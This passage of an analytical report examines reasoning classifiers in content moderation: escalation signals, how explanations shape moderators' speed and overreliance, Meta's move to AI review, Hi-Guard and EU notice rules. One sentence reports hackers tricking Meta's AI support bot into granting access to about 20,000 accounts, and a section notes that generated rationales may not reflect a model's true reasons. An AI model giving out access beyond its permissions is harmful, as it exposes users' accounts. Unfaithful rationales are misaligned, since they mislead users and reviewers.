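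The models gave inconclusive answers for less than 5% of the data, although they were wrong in 10% to 20% of cases in one of the datasets. The team therefore trained a small second model that used the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the inconclusive answers to predict whether each verdict was right. The team left out step-by-step reasoning because it had made the models more confident but less well calibrated.

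The table covers about 900 decisions from OpenAI's moderation dataset, and each model got 150 of them wrong. The number of errors left is derived from the F1 scores and escalation counts the team reports.

| Model | Escalated by the best single score | Errors left | Escalated by the trained predictor | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 331 | 33 | 148 | 45 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 258 | 24 | 212 | 27 |
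| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 315 | 33 | 227 | 39 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 248 | 30 | 162 | 42 |

The trained predictor needed far fewer reviews but left slightly more errors. For gpt-4o-mini, it escalated 16% of decisions and caught 105 of the 150 errors.

Bachar and colleagues report that this lowered the expected cost for gpt-4o-mini from $127 with no review to $38. Their formula appears to count part of the saving twice, because it subtracts the cost of an error when a reviewer catches one, even though the total already excludes that error. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the ratio they used, deciding everything automatically costs 150. The trained predictor costs 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140, so even a good predictor saves little when reviews cost that much. The best single score costs about 245.

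Results on short videos in 12 languages varied more. The predictor for gpt-4o-mini escalated 80 of about 300 videos and caught 38 of 45 errors. The one for gemini-2.5-flash-lite escalated only 20 and caught 8. A platform would have to retest the signal for each model and each kind of content.

### Disputed posts and costly mistakes

The posts that people disagree about are not always the ones where an automatic decision would be harmful. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this on 142,658 online comments from a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The classifier was a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text.

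A model that Yadav tested gave the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 59% of raters called it toxic. Overall, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most. Yadav then averaged the model's uncertainty over six narrower questions, such as whether a comment contained a threat or an insult. This average ranked a strongly disputed comment above a less disputed one about 75% of the time, but it did little better than chance on hate-speech data from another platform.

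The results were reversed when the goal was to reduce the combined penalty for errors and reviews. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for a missed toxic comment, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as review, so escalating the most disputed comments doesn't reduce the penalty. With the worked example's penalties of 5 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a review, removing the same comment would have an expected penalty of 2.5, and review would be worthwhile.

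The single score reduced costs more than the six questions did, but Yadav attributes this largely to coincidence. The model was so badly calibrated that a score of 0.5 corresponded to a probability of about 0.24, close to the point where the two automatic actions have the same expected cost. A platform with calibrated probabilities should rank cases by the lower of the two actions' expected costs, which in the worked example are 20p and 5(1 − p). If it wants moderators to settle disputes about values, it needs a separate signal for disagreement.

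### Length of reasoning and human decision time

A long trace from a reasoning model might indicate a hard case. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) tested whether models write more when people take longer to decide.

The study used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at random. Davidson created 210,000 synthetic social media posts that differed in the user's identity, slurs, swearing, topic and engagement figures. Each of 1,854 US adults saw a policy resembling Twitter's and fifteen pairs of posts, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then judged the same pairs. After removing very fast and very slow responses, Davidson analysed 29,664 pairs.

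All three models used more reasoning tokens on pairs of posts that took people longer. For each increase of one standard deviation in reasoning tokens, people took just over one second longer, compared with a median time of 11.2 seconds. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, and each model's token count rose by more than one standard deviation.

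Davidson suggests that long traces could mark cases for human review. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the models chose between two posts instead of judging one. Two posts with the same slur may be hard to rank even when both clearly break the policy. In Gemini's traces, a finding that both posts violated the policy typically came before the comparison of finer details, which fits this explanation. The study measured effort but not errors, so a platform would need to check whether its model's longest traces contain more wrong verdicts. It would also need a separate cut-off for each model, since Grok averaged about 1,600 reasoning tokens per pair and o3 about 300.

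### Why a slower model is not a substitute for a person

OpenAI's guide describes using Osprey, ROOST's rules engine, to handle simple cases with fixed rules and call gpt-oss-safeguard on ambiguous ones before escalation to manual review. The reasoning model may correct a mistake caused by misreading a complicated policy, but it has only the post, the policy and whatever else the platform's software supplies. A human moderator may have what researchers call side information, such as knowledge of a local insult or access to records that privacy rules keep from the model.

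A person can also have authority that a model lacks. Yadav notes that escalation makes someone responsible for the decision but doesn't necessarily uncover a correct answer. A slower model can choose one reading of "sensational context", but the company hasn't adopted that reading as its rule.

The slower reasoning model may also hide doubt about a case without resolving it. Suppose a small classifier gives a post a score of 0.5 because a relevant fact is missing, and the reasoning model then gives it 0.99. The post leaves the review band even though the fact is still missing. To prevent this, the platform could record the original reason for doubt with the case and let the reasoning model close the case only if it can resolve that kind of doubt.

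### Reviewing a random sample of automatic decisions

Whatever signal a platform uses, its reviewers mostly see the cases that the signal selects. User reports and appeals add others, but users never report many of the missed violations, so the error rate among reviewed posts is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions also gets no labels for the posts they never see.

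A random sample of automatic decisions gives every post a known chance of review, including those on which the model was confident, but the sample may have to be large. In the earlier example, the platform left 9,742 posts alone, of which 40 broke the rule. A random sample of 500 would contain about two of those 40, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of containing none. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 20. The platform removed only 95 posts automatically, so it could check them all. The platform can sample groups at different rates, as long as it picks at random within each group and adjusts for the rates when estimating the total number of errors.

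Lykouris and Weng object to setting aside reviewers only to label posts, because this can waste the reviewers' time when the queue is long. Their algorithm instead picks posts whose labels would most improve later decisions, and allows only one of them in the queue at a time. This is probably a better way to train the classifier, but the chosen posts are not typical, so the platform would still need a random sample to estimate how often its automatic decisions are wrong.

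## How explanations change moderators' speed, judgment and workload

OpenAI claims that gpt-oss-safeguard's explanations can reduce moderators' cognitive load, but experiments only partly support this. In one study, highlighting the relevant words made professional moderators slightly faster, while showing them which rule was broken made no difference. Good explanations also help people recognise subtle violations, but explanations often make people more likely to accept a machine's mistakes.

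### Four meanings of "less cognitive load"

| Meaning | How to measure it | How a reasoning classifier might help |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases | Cases sent to people, at a fixed error rate | Better verdicts and escalation |
| Less time per case | Seconds from opening a case to deciding it | A rationale saves a search through the policy |
| Less mental effort | Ratings that moderators give after the work | A rationale points to the question that matters |
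| Less exposure to disturbing material | Disturbing posts seen per hour, and changes in mood and fatigue | The classifier handles such posts before anyone sees them |

A rationale can't reduce the number of cases moderators review, because they read it after the case has reached the queue. Only better verdicts or better escalation can do that, and a label-only classifier that made equally good decisions would reduce the number just as much.

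NASA-TLX is a common questionnaire for measuring mental effort. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) uses a version in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 1 to 7. These ratings can conflict with measures of speed, since a moderator might decide faster but find the work more tiring.

*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) explains how a policy citation might save moderators effort. Moderators who have to open other windows to consult the policy lose concentration and make mistakes, so the paper recommends software that highlights the relevant section. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* claims that language models already reduce this burden, citing LLM-Mod, but the LLM-Mod study didn't measure moderators' workload.

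### Speed among professional moderators

The best evidence on speed comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 English posts. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and tagged. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

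| What moderators saw besides the post | Average change in time | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | +0.02 s | 20% | 28% |
| Highlighted words with tags | −1.34 s | 36% | 12% |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so the tags saved 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change measurably with either kind of explanation.

The result for the rule text suggests that naming the rule doesn't save time, at least for experienced moderators. None of the moderators were new, and in a survey afterwards, 80% said they read the rule only when in doubt and 12% said they ignored it. The rule text might help a new moderator, or a team that has just received a revised policy.

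Human annotators supplied the tags, so the experiment shows what good explanations can do but not what a classifier would produce. The researchers made 20% of the explanations wrong to imitate a fallible model, but the best model then available for this kind of tagging had an F1 score of only about 53%. A platform could ask a current reasoning classifier to quote the decisive words, but it would have to check how often the model chose the right ones.

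The order of the tasks also mattered. All three moderators who were slower with tags had started with them, and nearly half of the 25 found the posts unlike their usual work, so those three may have needed time to adjust.

### Help with posts that people misjudge

Written explanations may help moderators' accuracy more than their speed. In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowdworkers chose one of four actions for each of 30 social media posts. Ten of the posts were subtly toxic, ten looked toxic but were harmless, and ten were easy. Some workers saw no explanation. Others saw one, written by either GPT-3.5 or the researchers, that named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or explained why the post was harmless.

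| Posts | Accuracy with no explanation | With GPT-3.5's explanations | With expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 44.1% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
| Harmless but seemingly toxic | 56.0% | 53.9% | 63.7% |
| Easy | 85.4% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| All | 61.8% | 61.8% | 66.5% |

On subtly toxic posts, GPT-3.5's explanations raised workers' accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and the expert explanations raised it by 7.2. But GPT-3.5's explanations made workers less accurate on harmless posts, so they did not improve overall accuracy.

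The explanations also increased the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15 seconds. Workers who saw only the name of the targeted group, usually one or two words, were slowed almost as much, so reading can account for little of the delay. Of these workers, 56% called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. Shortening an explanation may therefore save no time and could even make the work harder.

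GPT-3.5, now several generations old, classified only 60% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 80% for GPT-4. Current models would probably come closer to the expert results, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

A newer experiment, reported in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of explanation. In it, 232 crowdworkers decided whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They always saw the judgment of one group of human annotators. For some conversations they also saw a model's prediction, and for others they saw short notes on evidence that the annotators' judgment did not reflect. A version of the language model Qwen3-8B, trained for this purpose, wrote the notes.

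The workers were right 49.8% of the time with no extra help, 48.2% with the prediction and 60.9% with the notes. The prediction was in theory more informative than the notes, but people didn't benefit from it. This is encouraging for explanations, although the notes gave people evidence that had been left out of an existing judgment, whereas a rationale usually gives reasons for the verdict it comes with.

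### When a rationale saves time overall

Suppose a platform escalates 20,000 cases and moderators spend 45 seconds on each. That takes 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours. If a rationale adds 5 seconds of reading and saves nothing, the same cases take about 278 hours. To get back to 250 hours, the platform has to cut escalations to:

900,000 / 50 = 18,000

The table gives the break-even point for other effects on reading and searching time.

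| Effect of the rationale | Seconds per case | Hours for 20,000 cases | Cases that take 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 s, saves nothing | 50 | 278 | 18,000 |
| Adds 5 s, saves 5 s | 45 | 250 | 20,000 |
| Adds 5 s, saves 15 s | 35 | 194 | 25,714 |
| Saves 7.4% overall, as the tags did at Snapchat | 41.7 | 231 | 21,598 |

The break-even figure of 18,000 holds only if the cases the platform stops escalating take as long to review as the rest. A classifier is more likely to settle the easy ones. If those take 15 seconds each and the platform removes 2,000 of them, reviewing the remaining 18,000 with rationales still takes about 267 hours. The platform would have to remove 5,000 easy cases to break even, leaving 15,000.

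It could also hide the rationale until moderators ask for it. If they opened it for one case in five, it would add an average of 1 second per case instead of 5, and the first break-even point would rise to about 19,565 cases. The survey at Snapchat suggests many moderators would use a rule citation this way.

These calculations leave out accuracy. A rationale that adds 5 seconds would be worth the time if it prevented enough serious mistakes, but saving time would not justify using rationales that are convincing enough to make moderators accept wrong verdicts.

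### Why people accept wrong verdicts

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one post was a joke implying that people from Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 generated an explanation describing it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the workers who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. The explanation apparently misled some workers even though they could read the post themselves.

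Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured this effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They showed 308 US adults answers to hard factual questions. GPT-4o wrote explanations for both right and wrong answers, and some answers included links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
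| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

A policy citation is more like a link than an explanation because it directs the reader to something they can check. That is a reason to test citations both alone and with a rationale. But checking takes time. When the answer they were given was wrong, participants spent an average of 1.39 minutes with links and 0.89 minutes with neither links nor an explanation, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. A short rule displayed beside the post would be much quicker to check than a web page.

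The effort needed to check an AI's answer may explain why results differ so much between studies. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh that effort against the benefit of checking. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Overreliance rose when the explanation was hard to understand, and fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for getting the task right.

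When a rationale relies on an exception for slurs quoted in a forum post, a moderator can check it in seconds because the exception and the decisive words are both on the screen. If the rationale depends on a word being a friendly greeting in a local dialect, a moderator who doesn't know the dialect can't quickly check it. Moderators may therefore find rationales most persuasive when they are least able to correct them.

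The most favourable result comes from a task where people could check the reasoning directly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. They scored 72.5% with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with only its answers, while the model alone scored 60%. LSAT questions usually contain all the facts needed to answer them, but many moderation cases don't.

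Other recent experiments were less favourable to explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on the AI and take longer, without making them more accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning made people more likely to accept both good and bad suggestions.

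Visible flaws in an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, 69.7% of people agreed with GPT-4o's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. A platform that edits explanations to read smoothly could therefore remove contradictions that would alert moderators to an error.

### One recommended rule or several possible rules

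A classifier that names one rule and explains why it applies may lead people to overlook another rule that fits better. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users make such reports, and users must give reasons.

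One group worked without AI help. Another saw a single recommended legal provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help handled one post that the AI got right and one that it got wrong.

| | One provision with a rationale | Arguments about several provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
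| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

On these figures, the single recommendation produces more correct reports only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The threshold is rough, because the 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance.

The AI misled participants most when it recommended a provision close to the correct one. A content classifier makes this kind of mistake when it cites a closely related rule, which looks plausible because it covers the right subject. Showing moderators the two or three closest rules might help them notice the mistake, though reviews would take longer. The participants were laypeople, and moderators who know the policy well may be harder to mislead.

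### Whether it helps to decide first

A platform could hide the classifier's verdict until the moderator has made a decision. This should make it harder to simply copy the classifier, but it gives up any time the rationale might have saved on the initial decision. Experiments also suggest that the advice still has a strong influence.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this on 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants judged each candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. In the second half, they also received a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more to the correct answer than either of the other two ratings. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

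| Reasoning shown | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The agreement figures are for the second half. People who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of information that only they had, even though they had made their own decision first and knew which information the AI lacked. Shortening the reasoning didn't solve this problem.

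This is a particular concern for cases that a classifier escalates because context is missing. The platform sends the Brazilian football post to a reviewer who knows about racist abuse in Spanish stadiums because the classifier may not. A fluent rationale for leaving the post up could make that reviewer trust their own knowledge less. In such cases, it might be better to show the reviewer only what the classifier couldn't determine.

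Advice affects experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI's recommendation and then assessed the case again. They gave the recommendation almost as much weight as their own first judgment, and relied on it more under time pressure. Some of this reliance may have been sensible, because the AI was sometimes right. But the effect of time pressure is worrying for moderation, where queues are long.

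### What remains when the easy cases are gone

A classifier that reduces the number of cases moderators review may still leave them with harder and more disturbing ones, depending on which cases it takes over.

Suppose half of the 20,000 escalated cases are easy and take 15 seconds each, while the other half take 75 seconds each, so the average is still 45 seconds. Suppose also that each half includes 1,000 disturbing posts, and that the platform schedules only as many hours as the work requires.

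| What the classifier takes over | Cases left | Hours | Average time per case | Disturbing posts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 250 | 45 s | 8.0 |
| The 9,000 easy, harmless cases | 11,000 | 213 | 70 s | 9.4 |
| The 1,000 easy, disturbing cases | 19,000 | 246 | 47 s | 4.1 |
| All 10,000 easy cases | 10,000 | 208 | 75 s | 4.8 |

The remaining cases are harder on average in every row, so the objection is correct about difficulty. Moderators' exposure to disturbing content rises only when the classifier removes the harmless cases and leaves the disturbing ones. That could happen under a policy like OpenAI's sample policy, which sends the most severe violations to a person even when the verdict is clear.

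Davidson's experiment suggests that cases that are hard for a model also tend to be hard for people, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to six models. A platform that expects moderators to keep their old pace after automation would therefore rush them through the cases that most need thought.

The moderators at Snapchat stressed that they still had to read posts for context, so a rationale may not spare them much exposure to harmful content. A good rationale can even add to that exposure, because explaining an implied stereotype means stating it outright.

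In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce exposure by changing the posts. They had 80 people moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments. The other groups saw them with the target hidden, with the offensive words softened, or with both changes and buttons to reveal the original text. Participants answered questionnaires about their mood and fatigue before and after the session.

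All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between them. The groups that saw softened words took about 25 or 26 minutes instead of 18, with about the same accuracy. Yet 75% of those who saw only softened words felt that the softening protected them. One session may be too short to detect a benefit that builds up over months, but the result shows why a platform shouldn't judge a tool only by asking moderators whether it helps.

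Park and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which blurring or greying images improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate. Text is harder to soften because the harm is mostly in its meaning.

### How to test the claim in live moderation

No published experiment appears to compare these three outputs in live moderation: a label and score, a rationale, and a rationale with a policy citation. Calabrese and colleagues tested professional moderators, but used posts from a public dataset and no written rationales. Sekwenz and colleagues tested a rationale with a legal provision, but their participants were laypeople in a mock network.

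A platform could run the missing experiment with one classifier and one escalation rule, changing only what moderators see. It would assign escalated cases at random to four displays:

- the label and score
- the label and score with a rationale
- the label and score with a policy citation
- the label and score with both

The citation-only display would test whether a checkable rule works better without an argument. Because of the order effects at Snapchat, each moderator should use every display for several shifts, in a random order and with some practice first. The experiment should also last long enough for moderators to learn how often the classifier is wrong, since their trust in it may change.

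Specialists who can't see the classifier's output would then judge a random sample of the cases. The platform should report moderators' accuracy separately for cases where the classifier was right, where its verdict was wrong, and where it cited the wrong rule. An overall average could hide overreliance, because a display that makes moderators agree with the classifier more often will look good whenever the classifier is usually right.

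This separation requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in moderators' accuracy from 70% to 65% on cases the classifier got wrong, the platform would need about 1,400 such cases for each display. If the classifier is wrong on a tenth of escalated cases, that means 14,000 cases per display and 56,000 in all, or more if some moderators are much more accurate than others. To need fewer new specialist judgments, the platform could add past cases with settled answers to the queue, including real mistakes by the classifier.

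The platform would also record time per case, NASA-TLX ratings at the end of each shift, and the number of disturbing posts each moderator saw. Because the escalation rule stays fixed, the experiment can't show whether the classifier reduces the number of cases. Testing that would require a separate comparison with a label-only classifier at the same error rate.

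## Whether platforms and users have grounds to trust the decisions

Last, OpenAI claims that written reasons make people trust automated decisions more. A survey could test that but couldn't show whether the decisions deserve the trust. Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whatever makes relying on it reasonable. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim for well-placed trust, which sometimes means trusting less.

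People also rely on a classifier for different things, so the evidence they need differs.

| Who | What they rely on it for | What would give them grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | The verdict and reasons in the case on their screen | Error rates for the kinds of case they see |
| Platform managers | The decisions that nobody reviews | Specialists' judgments of a random sample |
| Authors of posts | A correct decision, or a way to reverse a wrong one | A specific notice and an appeal that corrects mistakes |
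| People who report posts | Action against real violations | The same, for posts the platform leaves up |

A platform manager can reasonably adopt a classifier because it makes fewer mistakes overall, but that gives much less reason to trust it to a user who writes in a language it handles badly.

### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would phase in its more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

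Meta's early results mostly concerned fraud and impersonation. It reported that the systems caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which a review team had found. They also cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Such cases usually depend on a fact, such as whether a shop is genuine, so success in them is weak evidence that the systems can judge whether a joke attacks a group.

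By June, language models had taken over half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The 90% figure refers to review requests, not jobs, although Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), suggests that it refers to staff.

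Meta's spring layoffs cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The civil-society network APC writes in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that those laid off included people on integrity teams, which work against abuse of the platform.

Sources told the Financial Times that Meta's move to AI moderation would save billions of dollars a year, but that the company was introducing it too quickly and with poor measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism and says it is making the change for the sake of quality. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports results from Meta's tests since March, in which its models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations.

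*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a much worse account that Meta employees gave the Guardian in November. The employees said some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and others no longer existed. They also said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder to get mistakes fixed, and one employee said that even knowing someone at Meta was little help. Meta replied with the same 13% and 10% figures and said that users can appeal.

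The employees are anonymous and gave no error counts, and they may hear more about their company's failures than about its routine successes. But they are well placed to know how many colleagues they have left and whether anyone answers complaints, neither of which Meta's test measures.

Meta also wants its AI support assistant to show users why it took down their content and how to appeal. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. This was a security failure rather than a moderation error, but it is a reason to be cautious about sending people to a bot to get a decision corrected.

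### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta says it compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" is presumably a disagreement with one of them. It hasn't published the error rates behind the percentages, or said which model it tested, how many posts it used, or which languages and rules the test covered. The Financial Times reported that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, yet Meta gave the same two percentages in June and November.

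The figure is also an average. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, and the AI system then judges the same set. These counts are invented:

| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Other languages | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. A system can cover a language and still judge content in it badly, so Meta's figure and its employees' complaint could both be correct. Results for each language would do much to settle the dispute.

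Meta has not said whether its systems read the written policy when they make a decision. According to the Financial Times, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, much as a label-only classifier would. Meta's researchers have put written policy in the prompt in their training experiments, so the production systems may both learn from past decisions and read the policy. For now, Meta's results are evidence about language models in moderation, but they may not apply to classifiers that reason over written policy.

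### How Meta reports its error rate

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, Particle News' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with at least 52.7 million false positives across the two platforms.

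These figures describe the same record, but the first divides the mistakes by all content, most of which was never at risk of removal. The precision figures count only removals, so they are the relevant ones for someone whose post has been removed. They imply that up to one in ten removals on Facebook was wrong, and up to about one in eight on Instagram.

Meta reported a steady rate of mistakes for the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives more than doubled. The increase came before the March announcement, so the wider rollout can't explain it, though Meta was already testing the newer systems.

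Meta has also begun using AI to estimate how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If the model that enforces a rule and the model that measures violations share a weakness, the estimate will omit the same posts that enforcement missed. People would need to label at least part of the sample independently to catch those posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that reports will come out every six months from 2026, to match EU reporting dates, so the public will get these figures less often.

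### Hi-Guard in production

The Chinese platform Xiaohongshu has published more useful production results than Meta. Its model, Hi-Guard, takes the rules as input and writes out its reasoning.

Li and colleagues sampled 10% of the platform's content over ten days and ran it through the full moderation system. Hi-Guard's accuracy was 85.06%. On risky content its average precision was 51.09% and its recall was 79.14%. The share of content sent to human review fell by 56.38%, to 0.24%, or from about 5,500 posts per million to 2,400.

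This is good evidence that a platform can cut human review after installing a reasoning classifier. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning was responsible, because Xiaohongshu also added the written rules, a filter for safe posts and a new training method. Cutting review is an improvement only if the decisions that people no longer check are sound, and Li and colleagues don't report how often users appealed or won. Hi-Guard's precision was around 51%, so roughly half of the posts it put in a typical risky category didn't belong there, though some of them may have broken a neighbouring rule.

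Five professional moderators also compared Hi-Guard's reasoning on 170 posts with that of two simpler versions of it. They rated Hi-Guard's reasoning the best in 73.3% of cases, while neither simpler version exceeded 15.4%. The models had classified all 170 posts correctly, so the comparison shows which explanations moderators prefer for right answers but did not test whether they would notice a wrong answer.

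Li and colleagues describe a trust problem among the platform's own staff too. When earlier models gave no reasons, departments disagreed about whether a model was reliable and which part of the system needed work. Written reasoning could plausibly help engineers and policy staff find the fault together, although the team didn't measure whether it did.

### What EU law requires platforms to tell users

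Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a service that hosts users' content to send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a post, a payment or an account because content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The requirement covers demotion as well as removal. It doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam, or when the service has no electronic contact details for the user.

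| What the statement must contain | Where a platform could get it |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Enforcement software |
| The facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether a notice prompted the decision | Case records and the classifier's rationale |
| Any use of automation to find the content or decide the case | Case records |
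| The law or rule relied on, and why the content breaks it | The policy citation and rationale |
| How to seek redress | Standard text |

The statement must also, as far as reasonably possible, be precise enough for the user to contest the decision effectively. A notice that gives only "hate speech" as the reason would probably fail this test, so a classifier that can cite and apply a particular rule is useful here.

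Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may still fully automate the original removal.

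Meta promises a human decision on appeals against disabled accounts but doesn't mention appeals over single posts. Article 20 requires staff to supervise those too when they fall under the Act, but it doesn't specify how closely a person must look. A reviewer who approves the model's recommendation after a few seconds might satisfy the wording, but this would be a weak safeguard because moderators readily accept wrong advice. A platform could test its reviewers by including past mistakes with known answers among the appeals and counting how many they reverse.

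The Act could also help with the dispute over languages. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language, which could reveal a problem in Polish or Greek but not in Tamil or Bengali. APC argues that weaker integrity teams do the most harm in places such as South Asia, where platforms already respond slowly or poorly to appeals.

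### Why a rationale can fill the form without being the reason

Suppose the forum wrongly removes the post in which a user quotes a slur to report it. The classifier gives this rationale: "The post contains a slur, which H1 forbids." With the standard text added, the notice contains a fact, a rule and an explanation, and the user can understand it.

If the same post would have stayed up had the account listed a different country, then the country was one of the circumstances that led to the removal, but the notice doesn't mention it. Article 17 requires the facts "relied on in taking the decision". Read literally, this means the explanation must be faithful, but nobody can confirm that by reading the notice.

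The author can still use the rationale to argue that the exception covers quoted slurs, but it doesn't show whether the forum treats people from their country differently.

A platform can honestly adopt the rationale as its own justification if it first checks it against the post and the policy. The notice would then give the reasons the platform believes the removal is right, which it can defend on appeal, and would say separately that an automated system made the decision. It shouldn't present the rationale as a record of the model's thinking. However, platforms that send millions of notices can't check each one by hand, and it is unclear how regulators and courts will treat generated reasons.

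### How people respond to removal explanations

Most of what we know about users' reactions comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. People who received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post again.

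In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied user behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who were given an explanation for a removed post had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Explanations may also benefit people who see them given to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) compared users of two large communities who had seen such explanations with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen explanations later posted and interacted more.

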